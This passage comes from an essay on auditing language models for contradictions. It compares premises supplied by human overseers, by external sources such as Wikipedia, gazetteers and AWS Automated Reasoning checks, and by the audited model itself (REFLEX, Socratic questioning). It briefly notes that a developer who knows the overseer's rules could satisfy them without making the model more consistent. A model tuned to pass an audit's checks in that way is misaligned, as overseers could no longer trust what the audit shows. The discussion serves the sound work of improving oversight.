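That gain in accuracy should be discounted somewhat, because Kassner and colleagues also used the rules to build the answer key. They labelled by hand only the facts that no other fact implied, and inferred the rest from the rules. If a rule is wrong about some animal, the repair program and the answer key will contain the same error, and the error will count as an improvement. So the check can be circular even when people supply the premises, if the same premises are later used to test the corrections. The violation rate doesn't have this problem, because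 it needs no answer key.

In one of the repairs, reasonable rules combined to produce a false answer. Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several rules treated such traits as weak evidence of being a cat. Together, these rules outweighed a strong rule pointing the other way, so the program changed the answer to "a rat is a cat".

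An overseer could guard against this by recording how far she trusts each rule. In *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory*, an early draft of the work, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) had three crowd workers grade every rule from "always" (4 points) to "never" (0) and averaged the scores. Averaging hides disagreement between workers. A rule scores 2 if all three choose "sometimes", but also if they choose "always", "sometimes" and "never". The final version dropped the workers' grades and used two weights, one for exclusions and ordinary implications and the other for reverse rules, which infer a kind of animal from a trait. It therefore gives "dogs are mammals" and "dogs have tails" the same weight, though some dogs have no tail.

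In a brief trial, a person also corrected the false beliefs stored in BeliefBank after the first tenth of the questions, six on average. This raised final accuracy and consistency by 2 percentage points each, not counting the direct effect of the corrections. Kassner and colleagues also suggest asking the model for the rules, which would save labour but might add noise.

### Rules for answers that nobody can check

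The rules about dogs need someone who knows about dogs. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted rules that a person could verify even when the model's answers were beyond her. They wrote the general form as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here the x's are questions and f(x) is the model's answer to each. P is a relation between the questions, and Q is a relation that must hold between the correct answers whenever P holds. A person has to be able to verify both. For example, a team cannot win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament, it must therefore give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The overseer can check this without knowing how good Argentina are. The rule about the group stage is a bridging premise, and once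 she has accepted it she can apply it to every team.

An overseer may need little expertise to supply such a rule. Even a beginner at chess can see that rotating a board doesn't change who should win if there are no pawns and neither player can castle. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 such positions. It scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases and by more than 0.05 in 20.2%. The share of positions flagged as contradictory therefore depends heavily on the tolerance the overseer chooses.

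They also tested two language models on forecasts, counting an inconsistency as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event happens and that it doesn't must add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A record or running total must not move backwards over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
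| Forecasts for two events must obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models date from 2023, and Macaw from 2021, so the figures are out of date. They also can't be used to rank Macaw against GPT-4, because the two were tested on different rules. The method is still useful, but a developer who knows the overseer's rules can satisfy them without making the model more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong violations of the first rule dropped from 10.9% to 2.9%. Its violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to about five questions, so both may be chance, but there is no sign that prompting for one rule helped with the others.

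Fluri and colleagues deliberately favoured rules without exceptions, so that every violation would be a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer errors. Their legal test departed slightly from this by assuming that a worse record should never help a suspect get bail. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail, then made the records better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. The assumption is a norm rather than a fact of logic, although most people would call those decisions absurd. A defence lawyer might argue that someone with several past cases who attended every hearing has shown that he can be trusted to attend the next one.

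### How much an overseer may assume

Whoever writes the premises has to decide how much background knowledge to assume. The designers of the RTE competitions had the same problem, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount the dispute that followed in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). The competitions counted an inference as valid if a typical reader with common background knowledge would think the conclusion most likely true. In 2005, Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected that this definition was too vague. They wanted to limit how much world knowledge could be used and to separate clearly what a text entails from what it only suggests.

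Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis give the example of "three representatives are needed", which leaves room for a fourth in a contract, though in casual conversation most people would take it to mean exactly three. If a model says this in legal advice and later accepts four representatives, an overseer who reads the advice as conversation will see a contradiction, but a lawyer won't.

Christopher Manning took the other side in 2006. He argued that programs should draw the conclusions that people draw in practice, so tasks should feel natural to people with no training and should not prescribe which inferences are allowed. In *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), the abstract of a talk at Stanford, he set the goal of drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that requires. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, researchers never formally settled the question,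 but later datasets moved clearly towards Manning's position.

For an audit, Zaenen and her colleagues have the better argument. When an overseer flags an error, the developer cannot respond without knowing which facts the flag rests on. Manning's approach is still useful for finding candidates, because a model's users will read its answers with common sense and notice ordinary conflicts. An overseer could let untrained readers mark pairs that look wrong and then require a written premise before accepting any of them. The work on the 150 RTE problems followed much the same sequence, and fewer than a third of the original labels held without an added premise.

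### Disagreement that more votes do not settle

Settling a disagreement about a premise by asking more reviewers and taking the majority view assumes that there is one right answer and that the differences are noise. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested that assumption by having 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

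For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One model had a single cluster of ratings, and the other allowed several. If disagreement were only noise, the extra clusters would not help predict the ten ratings held back. For most pairs they did not help, and people broadly agreed. But in 20% of the pairs, a second cluster had more than a fifth of the weight, and when the two models' predictions differed, the model with several clusters usually did better. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

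A small panel handles premises that qualified reviewers disagree about badly. Suppose 30% of reviewers would reject a premise and 70% would accept it. A panel of three chosen at random and deciding by majority vote will reject it about 22% of the time, so whether the model receives a flag depends partly on which reviewers were chosen. A larger panel would accept the premise more reliably, but 30% of reviewers would still have reasons to reject it.

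Showing reviewers more of the conversation may not help either. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had people compare single words, then sentences containing them, then a sentence with a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, people broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but they split into two groups after reading a paragraph about boating on one particular canal. Longer texts are also more tiring, which could explain some of the extra variance, though tired raters would be more likely to give scattered ratings than to split into groups. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part of the work exploratory.

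These raters judged whole inferences rather than isolated premises, and writing the premise down should remove some of the disagreement. The Philip Morris case suggests that some would remain. The contentious pairs that Chan and colleagues studied in 2026 suggest that such disagreement persists.

### Accountability and expertise

The main argument for relying on the overseer is that a person is accountable for each premise. A developer who objects to a flag can ask the pharmacist why she accepted the premise, and she can defend or withdraw it. Her premises are also independent of the audited model, so the model's mistakes about drugs cannot cause her to miss a contradiction.

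The overseer can also choose the standard that answers are checked against. For example, a clinic may have decided that "avoid all NSAIDs" in its notes includes low-dose aspirin, even if doctors elsewhere use the phrase differently. No general database will contain that decision, so if the clinic wants to know whether a model's advice is consistent under the clinic's rules, the people who made those rules are the right source.

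The overseer's knowledge limits what she can check. She will miss a contradiction if she doesn't think of the premise that reveals it, and she may flag a false one if her premise is out of date. For example, doctors used to recommend daily low-dose aspirin to many older people at raised risk of a first heart attack. Since 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended against starting it for that purpose at 60 or over. An overseer who missed the change might flag a model for describing a 65-year-old as at risk and then advising against aspirin. The rules that Fluri and colleagues favoured avoid much of this problem because they test whether answers are consistent with each other, which takes little knowledge of the subject. But they would not catch the ibuprofen contradiction, which depends on a fact about a drug.

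### When the premise itself is in dispute

Suppose an overseer accepts the premise that no democracy bans an opposition party. A model answers one question by calling West Germany in the 1950s a democracy, and another by reporting that its constitutional court banned the Communist Party in 1956. The checker flags the two answers as contradictory, even though most historians would give both.

Germany's constitution lets the court ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order, which many people think protects democracy. Others think any such ban makes a country less democratic. They disagree partly about what "democracy" means, so more facts about 1956 won't settle the dispute. An overseer who gives the premise a probability of 0.95 and a colleague who gives it 0.3 will draw very different conclusions from the same flag, which gives neither of them a reason to change their probability.

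The overseer could narrow the premise to "no democracy bans a party merely for opposing the government". Far more people would accept that, but flagging a contradiction would then also require a premise about why the party was banned. If she gives the new rule a probability of 0.95 and her reading of the motive 0.7, the probability that the model has made an error is only guaranteed to be at least 0.65. Alternatively, she could keep the original wording as a definition. An election-monitoring organisation is entitled to decide that, for its purposes, a country that bans opposition parties is not a democracy. Its flags then show that the model uses the word differently, and the organisation should describe them that way in its report.

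A developer who treated such a flag as an ordinary error and trained the model until the flag disappeared would teach it a falsehood, either that West Germany was not a democracy or that it never banned the Communists. The choice of premises can also slant an audit, even when each premise is defensible. A government could include the rule that democracies do not ban parties but leave out one about jailing journalists, and the audit would then mostly flag answers about its rivals.

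As a safeguard, the overseer could have reviewers with different politics grade the premises before anyone runs the check, so that nobody rejects a premise because of the answers it would flag. The reviewers could use the five grades from "always" to "never", provided the overseer keeps each reviewer's grades and not just the average. An audit with 60 flags might then report that 48 rest on premises that every reviewer accepted, and list the other 12 separately, each with its disputed premise.

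## Premises taken from an external source

A pharmacist can defend every premise she writes, but she can write only a limited number. A gazetteer (a dictionary of places) lists thousands of facts such as "Salzburg is in Austria", and a drug database classifies more medicines than she could review in a year. An overseer who adopts such a source accepts most of its contents unread, so the source supplies whatever premises the checker takes from it. The overseer tends to learn whether an entry is reliable only after it has produced a flag.

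### Contradictions among 117 million web pages

AuContraire, a program that Ritter and colleagues built in 2008, provides an early and unusually detailed measurement of what external premises can do. It looked for contradictions between web pages by different writers, not between one model's answers, so its rates don't carry over to an audit, though many of its difficulties probably do.

The program first had to learn which relations allow only one value. Ritter and colleagues started with statements that another program had extracted from 117 million web pages, and kept the 1,000 most frequent relations. They then examined the spread of values for each relation. Of 70 statements about where Mozart was born, 66 gave Salzburg, 3 gave Germany and 1 gave Vienna, as expected with one right answer and a few errors. Statements about where he lived gave Vienna 20 times, Prague 13 times and Salzburg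 5 times, which suggests that a person can live in several places.

Shared names complicate this. The birthplaces of "John Adams" were spread over Braintree (12), Quincy (10) and Worcester (8), which Ritter and colleagues attribute to several men having that name. The program has to exclude ambiguous names to identify single-valued relations, but it needs those relations to identify the ambiguous names. It therefore starts with random guesses about both. It scores the relations using the names that currently look unambiguous, then scores the names using the relations that currently look single-valued, and repeats. The scores settled after five rounds.

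Ritter and colleagues kept the 20 relations with the highest scores. Only 15 of them were single-valued, so a quarter of the program's general premises were false before it compared any statements. These premises came from counting what web pages contain, and no person had approved them.

The program then collected pairs of statements that gave different values for the same name and relation. Ritter and colleagues labelled a sample of 8,844 such pairs by hand, consulting the original pages where necessary, and found 110 genuine contradictions, or 1.2%. To separate genuine contradictions from the rest, a statistical model combined evidence from WordNet, the gazetteer, name dictionaries, synonyms learned from the web and the program's own scores for ambiguous names into a probability that each pair was a real contradiction.

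On this sample, the program found about 21 of the 110 genuine contradictions and raised about 13 false alarms. Its precision (the share of flags that are right) was 0.62, and its recall (the share of genuine contradictions that it flags) was 0.19. Both were higher on an artificial test set in which half of the pairs were genuine contradictions, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.51.

Most of that difference comes from the proportion of harmless pairs. The result on the balanced set means the program wrongly flagged about 4.4% of the harmless pairs. At the same error rates, the web sample would have produced about 56 correct flags and nearly 390 false ones, so only one flag in eight would have been right. The program reached a precision of 0.62 on the web sample only by limiting its flags to the cases it rated most probable, which meant missing four out of five contradictions. An overseer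 who tests a checker on a balanced set and then runs it on ordinary answers can expect a similar drop.

### Missing places and shared names

Ritter and colleagues also examined the false alarms at a more lenient setting, with a precision of 48% and a recall of 29%. Of these, 49% came from names shared by different people or things, 34% from a missing fact that one thing is part of another, such as a town in a country, and 14% from a missing synonym. Only 3% came from errors in extracting the statements. The percentages are rough because there were only about 35 false alarms, but nearly all were failures of background knowledge.

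AuContraire's gazetteer contained only 41% of the locations in the data. Ritter and colleagues estimate that a complete gazetteer would have raised the program's overall score, the area under its precision-recall curve, by about 40%. When a place is missing, AuContraire can fail to rule out a false alarm. In a checker that flags only the conflicts it can derive, a drug missing from the source can instead cause a real conflict to go unflagged. Because gaps can either add flags or reduce them, an overseer can't tell from the flag rate alone whether a source has good coverage.

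Many of the gazetteer's matches were to a different place with the same name. Such a mistake can be harder to spot than a missing entry. Suppose a model answers "The clinic is in Cambridge" and "The clinic is in the United States", meaning Cambridge, Massachusetts. If the checker looks up the English city, it will add "Cambridge is in England" and flag the two answers as contradictory. Anyone who inspects the entry will find it correct, because the mistake was matching the answer to that entry. To be useful, a flag therefore has to record which Cambridge the checker chose.

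### Checking Wikipedia against itself

Newer systems search a large body of text for premises instead of relying on a fixed list. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called CLAIRE, which takes a single fact from Wikipedia and looks for anything in the rest of the encyclopedia that contradicts it.

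A language model runs the search for up to ten steps, retrieving passages, comparing them with the fact and using what it finds to choose the next query. It can also use a "clarify" action, which retrieves more text to distinguish people or things with similar names, and an "explain" action, which supplies background on an unfamiliar subject, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. At the end, CLAIRE gives the fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1.

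In one example that Semnani and colleagues count as an inconsistency, Wikipedia's article on hieroglyphs dated the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. A list of languages dated a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century. The two conflict only with a bridging premise from a third article, that the sentence is on that seal. However, 2690 is an approximate date only about ten years from the boundary between the centuries, and the third article gives "28th or 27th century BC". Under a strict standard of contradiction, all three could be true.

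Some of CLAIRE's premises come from the language model it runs on rather than from Wikipedia. For "explain", the system prompts the model to use what it already knows, with no retrieval. If an overseer audited GPT-4o with a version of CLAIRE that also ran on GPT-4o, the audited model would supply those premises. Running CLAIRE on a different model would avoid this, but a developer who disputed a premise would still have no retrieved source to check.

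Semnani and colleagues compared versions of the system that had neither, one or both of the extra actions. The version with both had the highest F1 score. Each score came from a single run, so chance may account for some of the difference. The system did better when it had the explanations, but that doesn't establish that they were true.

To estimate how often Wikipedia contradicts itself, Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from a 1 November 2024 copy of the English edition. Although CLAIRE can search the whole encyclopedia, people confirmed only 23 of the 44 facts it flagged. Those 23 are 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. Semnani and colleagues say the true rate is at least 3.3% because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. But the sample could have contained unusually many by chance, so 1.6% is a safer minimum.

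These figures help estimate how likely a Wikipedia premise is to be false. If the sampled fact is the wrong one in half of the confirmed conflicts, a randomly chosen fact has about a 1 in 60 chance of being false and contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. Errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts add to that chance. The share of false premises will be higher still among those behind an audit's flags.

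Contradictions within a source can also make a verdict depend on which article the checker retrieves. FEVEROUS is a fact-checking dataset whose labels are based on evidence from Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that other parts of Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. If an audit takes its premises from such passages, two runs with different search results could flag different answers.

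For a harder test, Semnani and colleagues assembled 955 facts, of which 34.7% were inconsistent with something else in Wikipedia. On the half they reserved for testing, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 75.1%, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen inconsistent fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing would give 50%. A simpler system that retrieved passages and judged them with one call to a language model reached 73.0%, about two points lower. Even that gap may overstate CLAIRE's advantage, because the people who labelled the facts worked from evidence that CLAIRE had gathered, and they could easily have labelled a fact as consistent if CLAIRE failed to retrieve a contradiction. The main results use GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

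All the systems often confused people or things with the same name, as AuContraire had seventeen years earlier. One gunmaking family had a Jonathan Browning born in 1805 and another born in 1859. Other errors came from rounding, translated titles and statements about different periods. A checker can also need specialist knowledge to recognise that two statements are consistent. One Wikipedia article gives the formula of the mineral chrysoberyl as Al₂BeO₄ and another gives BeAl₂O₄. A chemist can see that both describe the same compound, but a checker without that premise may report a conflict.

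Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent half an hour looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and half an hour on another article with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The study was small, and the articles were unusual because Semnani and colleagues had chosen them from ten they already knew contained several inconsistencies. Still, the result fits their observation that people judge contradictions well but struggle to find the relevant pages. An overseer could therefore use such a tool to find passages and still judge the premises herself.

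### Rules drawn from an organisation's documents

Some organisations already have the relevant facts in writing. For example, an airline has a refund policy, and its chatbot's answers about refunds should agree with it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checker for such cases, called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. Nearly all of these researchers work at AWS, so their results are the vendor's own.

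1. A language model reads the document in pieces and translates it into logical rules.
2. People who know the subject can inspect, test and correct the rules. This step is optional.
3. When the chatbot gives an answer, three language models separately translate it into a premise P, the circumstances it describes, and a conclusion C. By default, all three translations have to agree.
4. A solver, which is a program that carries out logical deductions, compares P and C with the rules, M.

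The system reports the answer as valid if M and P together imply C, and as invalid if they imply ¬C. If they imply neither, the answer could be true or false depending on something it leaves out. If M alone rules out P, the system reports the circumstances as impossible.

An answer is invalid when M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C. This condition has the same form as the definition of a bridged contradiction, with the organisation's rules as the background facts K. The separate result for impossible circumstances covers the case where an answer alone conflicts with K. The system normally checks the parts of one exchange against each other. To compare two answers, an overseer could enter one as P and the other as C, but An and colleagues did not test this.

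The main example shows why a solver can help. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the price is $35.75, so a chatbot tells her she can't afford it. Another rule lets visitors pay partly with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Using them cuts her discount to 25%, but 15 credits still bring the total down to $35.34. The solver found this option, whereas two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer even though the policy contained every fact they needed.

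AWS advertises its checker's accuracy in the title of *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). An and colleagues tested the system using rules that nobody had corrected. It judged 563 answers three times each, and wrongly approved an answer in only 10 of the 1,689 decisions. They report this as 99.4% "soundness", the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. In the 1,131 decisions about correct answers, the system approved only 169, a recall of 14.9%, and its overall accuracy was 42.4%. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the 99% claim to unambiguous translations, which leaves out many of the difficult cases.

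An and colleagues defend this trade-off by pointing out that a wrongly approved answer can do harm, while an unapproved one can be passed to a person. That is reasonable for a customer-service chatbot, but an answer can also go unapproved because it is incomplete or because the three translations disagree, not only because it contains a contradiction. An and colleagues counted every result other than "valid" together, so their figures don't show how many of the reported contradictions were real, which an auditor would need to know.

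One false alarm came from the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy first says that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, then later lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The language model turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions and added a second rule that anyone denied boarding gets a refund. Together, the two rules imply that no one can be denied boarding on a flight that operates. When a chatbot correctly answered that a passenger in this situation could have a refund, the system reported the circumstances as impossible.

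After people spent several hours correcting the rules, wrong approvals on 62 test cases fell from two to none, and approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The improvement on new cases may be smaller, because the people making the corrections had run some of the tests along the way and held back only about a third. They also found gaps in the policy that no translation could fill. For example, the policy offers a possible refund if departure is at least five hours late, but only the airline can decide whether this applies to passengers who travelled anyway, because the policy doesn't make that clear.

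### Who approves the rules

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) described the rules as "expert-created", although An and colleagues make expert review optional. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, instructs customers to review the extracted rules, test them and save a fixed version before using it, so the customer is formally responsible for approving the rules.

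Proper approval can take a long time. The system extracted 1,467 rules from one 274-page document, and at two minutes a rule, a reviewer would need about 49 hours to read them all. If she does, she supplies the premises, but if she approves them after looking at only a few, the checker is relying on a language model's interpretation of the document.

AWS has since automated part of the work. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that works out how to change the rules so that they pass the customer's tests. According to AWS, the customer approves each change before it takes effect. But a mistaken test can lead to a mistaken rule, and if a busy customer used the chatbot's own answers as the expected results, the chatbot would be shaping the rules meant to check it.

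Researchers outside AWS also treat translation as the weak point. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) says that reliability depends critically on how the language model is prompted, and that the model's output needs independent validation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett test translations of two Texas legal codes. A model formalises a statement, turns the result back into English and formalises it again, and then a solver compares the two formal versions. If the versions differ, at least one step has gone wrong. If they agree, the translation is more likely to be faithful, although the model could have misread the law in the same way twice.

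Even correct rules cover only the subjects they mention. The AWS documentation gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may report the claim as valid. An auditor who saw only that result would not know that the check had ignored the word "fake".

### Entries that were true once

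A source can also go out of date. Suppose a model answers "Article 5 of the NATO treaty protects only NATO members" and "Article 5 protects Sweden". A checker using an encyclopedia from 2023 would add that Sweden is not a member and flag the answers as contradictory. Sweden joined in March 2024, so both answers are correct.

Updating the source doesn't always solve the problem, because an answer may concern an earlier period. President John Adams was born in a part of Braintree that separated in 1792 and became Quincy. A page that gives his birthplace as Braintree and another that gives it as Quincy may both be right, and some of the spread in birthplaces that Ritter and colleagues attributed to different men may have come from the president alone. A gazetteer of present-day towns would list Braintree and Quincy as separate places. To compare the statements, a checker needs dated entries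 and the date each answer is about. CLAIRE sometimes reported conflicts between facts from different periods.

A fixed copy of the source helps an audit because two people can repeat the check with the same premises, which is why Semnani and colleagues used a dated copy of Wikipedia. The AWS system likewise uses a saved version of the rules. But if the airline changes its refund policy and nobody updates that version, the check will start flagging correct answers. The audit report should therefore include the source's date, and someone should check whether anything has changed since then before asking the developer to correct a model.

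### Choosing between sources that disagree

Sometimes the overseer has two current sources that contradict each other. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, tested how language models cope with this. They collected 920 pairs of web documents that gave opposite answers to health questions, such as whether mobile phones cause cancer. For each question, experts had settled on an answer backed by scientific evidence. The models had to answer yes or no with neither document, with one of them or with both. These are the results for two OpenAI models:

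| Documents provided | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% correct | 80.2% correct |
| Only the correct one | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Only the incorrect one | 64.5% | 42.3% |
| Both, with the correct one first | 94.5% | 83.3% |
| Both, with the incorrect one first | 81.1% | 78.8% |

The study measured answers to questions, not contradictions between answers, and both models are now old, but the results are still relevant to how a checker obtains its premises. Given the same two documents, GPT-4o was more than 13 points less accurate when the incorrect one came first. If a language model chooses premises from search results, the order of the results could determine which answers it flags. The low scores with only an incorrect document are harder to interpret because the models were instructed to base their answers on the document provided, so a model that followed the instructions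 perfectly would have got every question wrong.

Choosing an authority can be difficult even for experts. For the question "Can coffee help you lose weight?", the dataset lists yes as the correct answer. The supporting evidence is an analysis which concluded that caffeine "might promote" weight loss, while the document the dataset counts as correct praises green coffee. Many doctors would want to qualify that answer, so the premise "coffee helps people lose weight" would be contested even though it has a citation.

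Which source should prevail depends partly on what the model's answers are about. Ryanair's policy is the best authority on what the policy allows, but not on what a passenger can legally claim, because EU law gives passengers rights that an airline's policy cannot remove. A checker that used the policy for both questions could flag a correct statement of the law as a contradiction. The overseer should decide which source governs each kind of question before running the check.

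An external source may also not be independent of the model being checked. Semnani and colleagues note that developers train language models on Wikipedia. If an article wrongly classifies a drug and the model has learned the mistake, its answers may agree with the faulty premise and produce no flag. Outside premises avoid the circularity of asking the model directly, but they can't reveal errors that the model learned from the same source. To catch these errors, the overseer needs a source that the model has not learned from, or a pharmacist who checks the entry against other evidence.

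### Tracing a flag back to its entry

Defenders of external sources can answer much of this by pointing out that a cited source can be inspected and corrected. If a developer thinks a flag is wrong, she can look up the entry and show that it is out of date or about a different Cambridge.

Both recent systems support such inspection. CLAIRE's browser extension links each possible inconsistency to its evidence. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announces a change that lets users compare each extracted rule with the passage it came from. In the Ryanair case, the system returned the two rules behind the false alarm, which led the reviewers to the missing exception. Semnani and colleagues report that Wikipedia editors have since resolved many of the contradictions they had tagged.

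The annotators Semnani and colleagues recruited all had graduate degrees, and CLAIRE had already collected the evidence for them, but they still spent an average of 6.5 minutes labeling each fact. At that speed, checking 44 flags would take nearly five hours. That is manageable, and far less than reviewing every possible pair of answers would take, but the time grows with the number of false alarms.

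The reply also works better for wrong entries than for missing ones. The developer has a reason to challenge a wrong entry that produces a flag, but a missing entry may produce no flag, so nobody has a reason to look for it. The overseer can search for such gaps by sampling the model's answers, listing the drugs, places or rules they mention, and counting how many the source contains, as Ritter and colleagues did for their gazetteer.

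## Premises taken from the audited model

If a drug database has no entry for a medicine, an overseer can always ask the audited model about it. If she uses the reply, the checker compares the model's other answers with facts that came from the model itself. Socrates uses the same procedure in Plato's dialogues, where he refutes people with premises they have granted him.

### Socratic questioning

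Scholars call Socrates' method the *elenchus*, from a Greek word for refutation. Much of the modern debate about it goes back to a 1983 article by Gregory Vlastos. *Socratic Philosophizing* (2012), a survey of that debate, gives Vlastos's account in five steps.

1. Someone asserts a thesis as his own belief.
2. Socrates gets him to agree to some further premises.
3. Socrates argues from those premises, not for them.
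4. The two agree that the premises imply that the thesis is false.
5. Socrates claims to have proved the thesis false.

In the *Charmides*, Charmides proposes that sound-mindedness is restraint. He then grants that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes isn't. It follows that the two are different, so he and Socrates drop the definition. But Charmides could have kept it and withdrawn one of the premises. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus", because Socrates has shown only that the thesis is inconsistent with premises that nobody has argued for. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* describes the same problem in the *Euthyphro*. When Euthyphro's other admissions contradict his definition of the pious, Socrates concludes that the definition is false, usually without asking whether the admissions were at fault.

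Vlastos thought that Socrates could close the gap with two assumptions. The first is that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that imply its denial, so if Charmides withdrew a premise, Socrates could start again from something else Charmides believed. The second is that Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent. Together they imply that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true, because a false one would contradict true ones he also held. Since Socrates accepts the premises too, they must be true.

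Richard Kraut replied that Socrates had only a finite number of arguments and could not seriously believe that he would always find another. Kraut also thought the assumptions were unnecessary, because every proof starts from premises that nobody has argued for, and Socrates needed only premises that seemed compelling. Vlastos then conceded that the first assumption has no support in the dialogues outside the *Gorgias*.

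Vlastos's first assumption would be no safer in an audit. If a model swapped the names of two drugs in all its output about them, it would produce no true statement about either drug that could contradict the false ones. Kraut's answer does apply to an audit. If the pharmacist finds the model's premise compelling, she can conclude that one of the two answers is wrong. But she is then supplying the premise herself, because she is relying on her own judgement of it.

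Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, argues that the elenchus proves less than Vlastos thought. On his reading, Socrates requires only that the other person believes a premise and recognises that he does. The person believes his thesis in the same way, so nothing in the conversation makes the premises more credible than the thesis. Socrates can therefore establish only that the thesis and the premises are not all true. An overseer who takes her premises from the model can likewise show only that the model's statements are not all true. She can use the premises as commitments, statements the model has to stand by or withdraw, without assuming they are true.

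Benson also explains why Socrates has to ask. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates tells Polus that Polus believes suffering injustice is better than doing it, because this follows from other things Polus accepts, although Polus insists that he believes the opposite. Even so, Socrates doesn't use such a belief as a premise until he has taken the person through the deduction. Similarly, if a model warns that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, a known risk of NSAIDs, an auditor may suspect that the model classes ibuprofen as an NSAID, but she should not use that as a premise until the model confirms it when asked.

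### REFLEX, step by step

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) automated a similar procedure. Their earlier system, BeliefBank, needed people to prepare the rules in advance, but REFLEX gets both the facts and the rules from the model. REFLEX works on multiple-choice questions, so it compares candidate answers to a single question rather than answers from separate conversations. One example asks whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth.

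1. REFLEX turns each option into a statement: "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth".
2. The model generates reasons that would together imply each statement. For the giraffe, these are that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. For the spider, they are that rodents give live birth and that a spider is a rodent.
3. REFLEX asks the model whether each reason is true, and whether the reasons imply the statement. It records a level of confidence for each reply.
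4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the reasons themselves, down to a fixed depth.
5. It adds the negation of every statement, such as "spiders do not give live birth", and a constraint that exactly one of each pair should be true. At least one option must be true, and preferably only one.
6. A solver looks for the cheapest way to make everything consistent. Overriding a statement or a rule costs more if the model was confident of it.

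When asked about each animal separately, the model labeled both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth" as true, with higher confidence for spiders. It also labeled "spiders do not give live birth" as true. The solver removed the contradiction by labeling "spiders give live birth" as false, which left the giraffe as the answer.

The third step is needed because a model may generate "a spider is a rodent" as a reason and then reject it when asked. If it accepts the statement, the outcome depends on how confident it is. In an invented example, the penalty is 0.3 for overriding "a spider is a rodent", 0.8 for "spiders give live birth" and 0.9 for "spiders do not give live birth". Overriding any other statement, or breaking a constraint, adds a penalty of 1. Changing nothing gives a total of 2, because the two statements about live birth contradict each other and both animals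 remain as answers. Rejecting the first two statements resolves both problems for a total of 1.1, so the solver does that.

Now suppose the model is much surer that a spider is a rodent (0.95) and much less sure that spiders do not give live birth (0.2). Rejecting the two false statements would carry a penalty of 1.75. Rejecting the true one carries a penalty of only 0.2, plus 1 for leaving two answers, for a total of 1.2, so the solver rejects the true statement. The choice of repair depends on the model's confidence, and the procedure uses no outside facts about spiders.

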